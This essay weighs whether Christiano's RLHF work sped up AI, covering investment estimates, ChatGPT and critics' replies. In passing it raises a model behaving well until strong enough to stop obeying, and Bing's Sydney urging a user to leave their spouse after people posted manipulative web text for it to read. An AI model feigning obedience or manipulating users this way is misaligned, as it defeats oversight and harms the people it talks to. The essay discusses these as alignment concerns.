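In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) writes that he thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people rate a model's actions and train it to take the ones they rated highly. He expected simple versions of this to run into trouble, because people can't always tell what an action will lead to, and a model might behave well until it was strong enough to stop obeying. But before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to had a more practical objection, that human judgements cost too much to train on, so they took no interest in the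 deeper problems. He hoped a working system would answer that objection and give researchers something to improve.

The first project, in 2017, went surprisingly well. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI that year and in 2018 started a larger team to apply the method to language models. After Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over the team and refined the method. Once it seemed ready, other staff began putting it into products, and Christiano left at the start of 2021. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and two months later it had an estimated 100 million monthly users.

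### Christiano's defence

Christiano argues that later alignment research needed the work on RLHF. In one proposed method, called debate, AI systems argue with each other in front of a human judge. Like RLHF, debate has to train systems on expensive judgements, so it uses many of the same components. He also thought it would be hard to interest people in the flaws of a method that nobody had built.

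He gives several reasons for thinking that the harm was small. He wrote in 2023 that RLHF mattered little to AI companies' revenue at the time because imitation worked nearly as well. As it came to matter more, other people would have been increasingly likely to develop it. Safety researchers are also a small part of the field and mostly aren't trying to speed it up, so he expects them to cause little of its total progress. Avoiding RLHF would also have created an overhang, in which people underestimated language models for longer and then invested more abruptly once they noticed what the models could do. He would rather the first training runs for transformative AI cost $10 billion than $1 billion, since a field that already spends heavily has less room for a sudden increase.

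Christiano also thinks it is generally unwise to delay AI by keeping it bad at doing what people want. He compares this to opposing a simpler tax code so that voters keep hating taxes.

Some critics object that RLHF hides problems, because it trains a model to stop doing things that look bad, and some harmful things look fine. Christiano replies that researchers can still study models trained without it. If RLHF hadn't existed, he expects companies would have covered up the same faults with cruder fixes instead of looking for deeper ones. That is plausible for a company in a hurry to sell a product, but he offers little evidence for it.

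In a footnote, he says his work on RLHF and early language models probably put him among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI in those years, but not among the top ten. He thinks he sped up progress by a few tenths of a per cent and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3 per cent of four years is about four days. But the ranking is in tension with his argument that safety researchers contribute little, because a field's average contribution is a poor guide to how much its most influential members contribute.

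### Ten billion dollars

A commenter whom Christiano calls Oliver disagreed strongly. He believed that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020. In his view, ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and affected AI research as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF.

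Christiano at first found the $10 billion figure unreasonable. Many other things had influenced investment, including Google's decisions, the success of earlier models and the existence of OpenAI. If each were credited with an effect that large, he argued, the effects would add up to far more than the variation in investment they were supposed to explain.

Oliver then showed how he had reached his figure. He guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 was $200–500 billion and that it could easily vary by half from year to year. If new products caused half of that variation, they accounted for $50–125 billion. ChatGPT's $10 billion would then be between 8 and 20 per cent of the products' share, which seemed modest for the most successful AI product so far. (Another commenter thought the total much too high, and guessed that the major companies would invest about $50 billion between them.)

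Christiano hadn't realised that Oliver was defining investment so broadly, and on that definition he was probably happy to agree. He also corrected his own objection, because the squares of independent influences add up, not the influences themselves. A hundred independent causes that each move investment up or down by $10 billion will together typically move it by only $100 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100². So ChatGPT could account for $10 billion, and many other causes could have effects of the same size.

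They still disagreed about how much the extra investment sped up advanced AI. Christiano guessed that 2 to 5 per cent more total investment would bring it forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. He thought that withholding ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks, counting all the effects of the release. Oliver thought this money would go more directly into building general AI than most AI investment does, so he gave it a multiplier of 3 to 5, which would raise Christiano's one to two weeks to three to ten. Oliver's final estimate was 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse.

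| | Christiano | Oliver |
|---|---|---|
| Extra investment because of ChatGPT | Probably accepts 2–5% | $10 billion out of $200–500 billion, or 2–5% |
| How much sooner advanced AI arrives because of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |
| RLHF's share of ChatGPT's effect | Small, because imitation would have done nearly as well | At least half |

The figures in weeks are for the release of ChatGPT, not for the safety researchers' decision to develop RLHF. If RLHF deserves half the credit, Oliver's estimate for it falls to between 4 and 8 weeks, and it falls further if somebody else would have developed the technique a little later. Christiano made a similar point when he suggested asking how many dollars of investment moved, and how far forward in time. Spending $10 billion six months early speeds up AI much less than spending $10 billion that investors would otherwise have kept.

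Neither man measured anything, and Oliver described himself as hugely uncertain about how much more a dollar of general AI research speeds up AI than a dollar spent on applications. But the exchange was still useful because they found that they mostly agreed about the $10 billion, despite seeming to disagree at first. Their important differences were over how the money affects research and whether ChatGPT needed RLHF at all.

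### Would imitation have been enough?

OpenAI had sold access to two models that allow a fairly direct comparison. It trained text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning and text-davinci-003 with RLHF, starting from the same kind of base model. Christiano had seen comparisons showing real but modest differences. He attributed ChatGPT's success mainly to its being a free, convenient chatbot at a time when few people knew how good language models had become.

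Users disagreed about when the big improvement came. One who had worked with OpenAI's models most days for a year thought it came with text-davinci-002, before RLHF. Another had found text-davinci-002 unimpressive when testing it in conversation, but noticed a clear difference the day ChatGPT came out.

The comparison also has two weaknesses. OpenAI may have changed other parts of the training between the two models. It had also trained text-davinci-002 partly on answers that people had rated highly, which some researchers would count as a form of RLHF. The test therefore compares two ways of using human judgements more than it compares RLHF with plain imitation.

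Comparing average quality may also mislead. One commenter guessed that RLHF improves good answers only a little but does much more to prevent bad ones. Suppose one chatbot says something appalling once in 1,000 conversations and another once in 100,000. Most users would hardly notice the difference, but over ten million conversations a day, the first would give 10,000 appalling answers and the second 100, so a large company might release only the second.

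Microsoft seemed to provide a test in February 2023, when it added a chatbot to its search engine Bing. The chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, behaved much worse than ChatGPT. Daring Fireball's *Bing, the Most Exciting Product in Tech* (2023) describes it as trying to convince a user to leave their spouse. Willison's *I've been thinking how Sydney can be so different from ChatGPT* summarises an explanation proposed by the writer Gwern Branwen. On this account, Microsoft had licensed an advanced OpenAI model and hurried to release it before Google had a rival product. OpenAI might not have shared its years of user feedback, so Sydney might have had no RLHF.

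Oliver saw this as strong evidence for his side. If Branwen was right, Microsoft had used the next best method for several months and ended up with a product Oliver called "economically unviable". He predicted that Microsoft would have to use RLHF to fix it, and was willing to bet that more supervised training alone would leave much worse failures than ChatGPT's.

Branwen later considered his explanation confirmed. But even if Sydney had no RLHF, that may not be why it misbehaved. It repeated itself in a way that text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, though neither had RLHF in the narrow sense. This suggests that Microsoft did the supervised training badly. Sydney could also read web pages, and some users posted text online to manipulate it. *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* also raises the possibility that such failures are harder to remove from larger models. Sydney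 is therefore good evidence that a rushed chatbot without RLHF can fail badly, but only weak evidence about what a careful team could have done without it.

### If someone else would have done it anyway

Another commenter argued to Christiano that the safety researchers' work on RLHF was at best neutral if others would have developed it anyway, and harmful if they wouldn't have, because it made AI more capable. This resembles the consistency test for the sensor grant, in which anyone who discounts the harms of a push must also discount its benefits.

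Christiano replied that doing something sooner, or in a different way, still matters. He thought making things happen sooner was the main effect of most work in science and engineering. He also rejected the second half of the dilemma, arguing that if nobody else would have developed RLHF, the work had a downside, but people would still need to weigh it against the benefits.

The harm and the benefit both depend on when other developers would have had a usable version of RLHF. Suppose, using invented dates, that in 2022 language models became good enough for a popular chatbot and for the more ambitious alignment methods that build on RLHF. If other developers would have had a usable version by 2021, the safety team's early start brought neither the chatbot nor those methods forward. If they would have needed until 2024, it brought both forward by two years. The harm and the benefit shrink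 together, as the commenter implied, but in the two-year case the net effect could be good or bad.

Christiano's account weakens the case for a large benefit. He had expected debate and related methods to start working on models the size of Curie, a smaller relative of the full GPT-3, but he was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. Most of the follow-up research didn't work well on GPT-3 either, and seems to have started working only with later models. He considers this the most convincing argument that the early work had little impact, because safety researchers could have studied methods suited to small models while they waited for someone else to develop RLHF.

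### A higher standard of proof

The AI safety company Conjecture replied to Christiano in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023). It argued that anyone who sees more than a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe from AI should regard faster public progress in AI as obviously bad, and should demand overwhelming evidence before making an exception.

Conjecture doubts that somebody else would soon have developed RLHF. Few researchers work at the frontier of machine learning, and before ChatGPT they were under little commercial pressure, so a good idea could go unused for some time. Conjecture also warns that if every alignment researcher excused a small acceleration in this way, the accelerations would add up. This is the same problem as in the example of ten people who each release GPT-2, and it is a strong reply to anyone advising a whole community.

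The post's argument about compounding is weaker. In the comments, a co-author imagined a discovery that attracts $2 billion of extra investment, which then grows by 20 per cent a year. After ten years, the $2 billion becomes about $12 billion. But if the rest of the field grows at the same rate, a field that started with $100 billion has about $620 billion, and the extra money is still 2 per cent of the total. The field is about 40 days ahead of its old path at both the start and the end. Another commenter noticed that the supposedly small advance in the post's graph was as large as what the rest of the world would achieve in a third to a half of the time left before catastrophe.

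A better reason for a high standard is that researchers have something to gain. Conjecture points out that investors, journals and the press reward new capabilities, so people will find arguments for them faster than arguments against. A commenter who had worked on alignment at DeepMind replied that the pressures he knew favoured safety, because his colleagues and friends approved of safety work and he disliked the thought of contributing to a disaster. Christiano accepted part of the worry. He wrote that people tend to underestimate the risks of their own work, partly because the least concerned people end up doing it, and he thought some outside oversight was reasonable.

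One commenter on Conjecture's post asked for numbers instead and suggested a formula:

harm from side effects ÷ benefit of safety work = A × B × C

A is the share of AI researchers who work on existential safety. B is how much each of them speeds up capabilities, compared with someone who works on capabilities directly. C is the harm of bringing capabilities forward by a month, divided by the benefit of bringing safety research forward by a month. The commenter suggested 1 to 10 per cent for A, 10 per cent for B and 10 for C. Multiplied together, these make the harm between 1 and 10 per cent of the benefit. The result depends mostly on B, and the commenter thought that many people in AI safety would put it at 1 or even 10. If A is 1 per cent and C is 10, the harm equals the benefit when B reaches 10.

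For a decision about one project, B should describe that project rather than safety research in general. Someone who agrees with Oliver about ChatGPT would give RLHF a much higher B than most theoretical work. The formula also assumes that the project advances safety as much as the average project does. Christiano's own misjudgement about debate casts doubt on that part of his case.

### What later years can settle

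In the podcast interview *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, Patel asked Christiano about the billions of dollars that had followed ChatGPT. Christiano guessed that the publicity had done net harm by speeding up AI, but much less harm than speeding up all of AI by the same amount would have done, because governments had also started to prepare sooner. He thought that without ChatGPT, GPT-4 or a successor would have caused the same stir, with less time left before AI became dangerous. He still believed that alignment work reduced the risk of AI taking control by enough to justify the acceleration. He described RLHF as "mostly a case of acceleration" of something he had expected to happen anyway.

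His prediction that the technique would become more important has held up, at least for the reinforcement learning part. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which it trained largely by rewarding correct answers to problems in subjects such as math and programming. By 2026 reinforcement learning was so central to OpenAI's work that the company had to decide separately when to restart its largest planned run. These systems show that reinforcement learning on language models is valuable, but they don't show that human feedback was, because rewarding correct answers is different from rewarding what people prefer.

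Christiano's claim that imitation worked nearly as well looks weaker now. Developers still train chatbots on people's comparisons of answers, an expense they would presumably avoid if copying good examples were enough. Some have replaced the reward model with simpler methods that learn directly from the comparisons, so he may have been right that less elaborate techniques could achieve much of the same result. None of this shows whether a somewhat cruder ChatGPT would have failed in 2022, when people had little to compare it with.

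Investment has grown far beyond the sums in the argument. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of the world's AI chips roughly tripled in 2025. That growth rate provides a rough check on Christiano's conversion from money to time. If computing power triples every year, having 2 to 5 per cent more of it puts the field about one to two weeks ahead, close to his guess. If it grew by only 20 per cent a year, the same increase would put the field about 6 to 14 weeks ahead. So a fixed percentage of extra investment saves less time in a fast-growing field.

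But the check assumes that ChatGPT didn't cause the growth. If it started a race that is still driving investment, 2 to 5 per cent is far too low, and Oliver's concern about a small chance of a much larger effect was justified. If investors would have noticed GPT-4 a few months later and behaved the same way, the percentage may be about right. The tripling is consistent with both accounts. Christiano's overhang argument is just as hard to test, because nobody can observe how suddenly investment would have risen after a later start.

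We also can't know when someone else would have developed RLHF. Oliver argued that the best evidence would be teams working on it at other laboratories with no connection to Christiano. He discounted Anthropic because many of its staff came from OpenAI, and Irving had taken his experience to DeepMind. Every laboratory that adopted the technique after 2022 had already seen ChatGPT succeed. Internal research plans from before then would be more informative, since they could show whether anyone without these connections was preparing to train a chatbot on human preferences.
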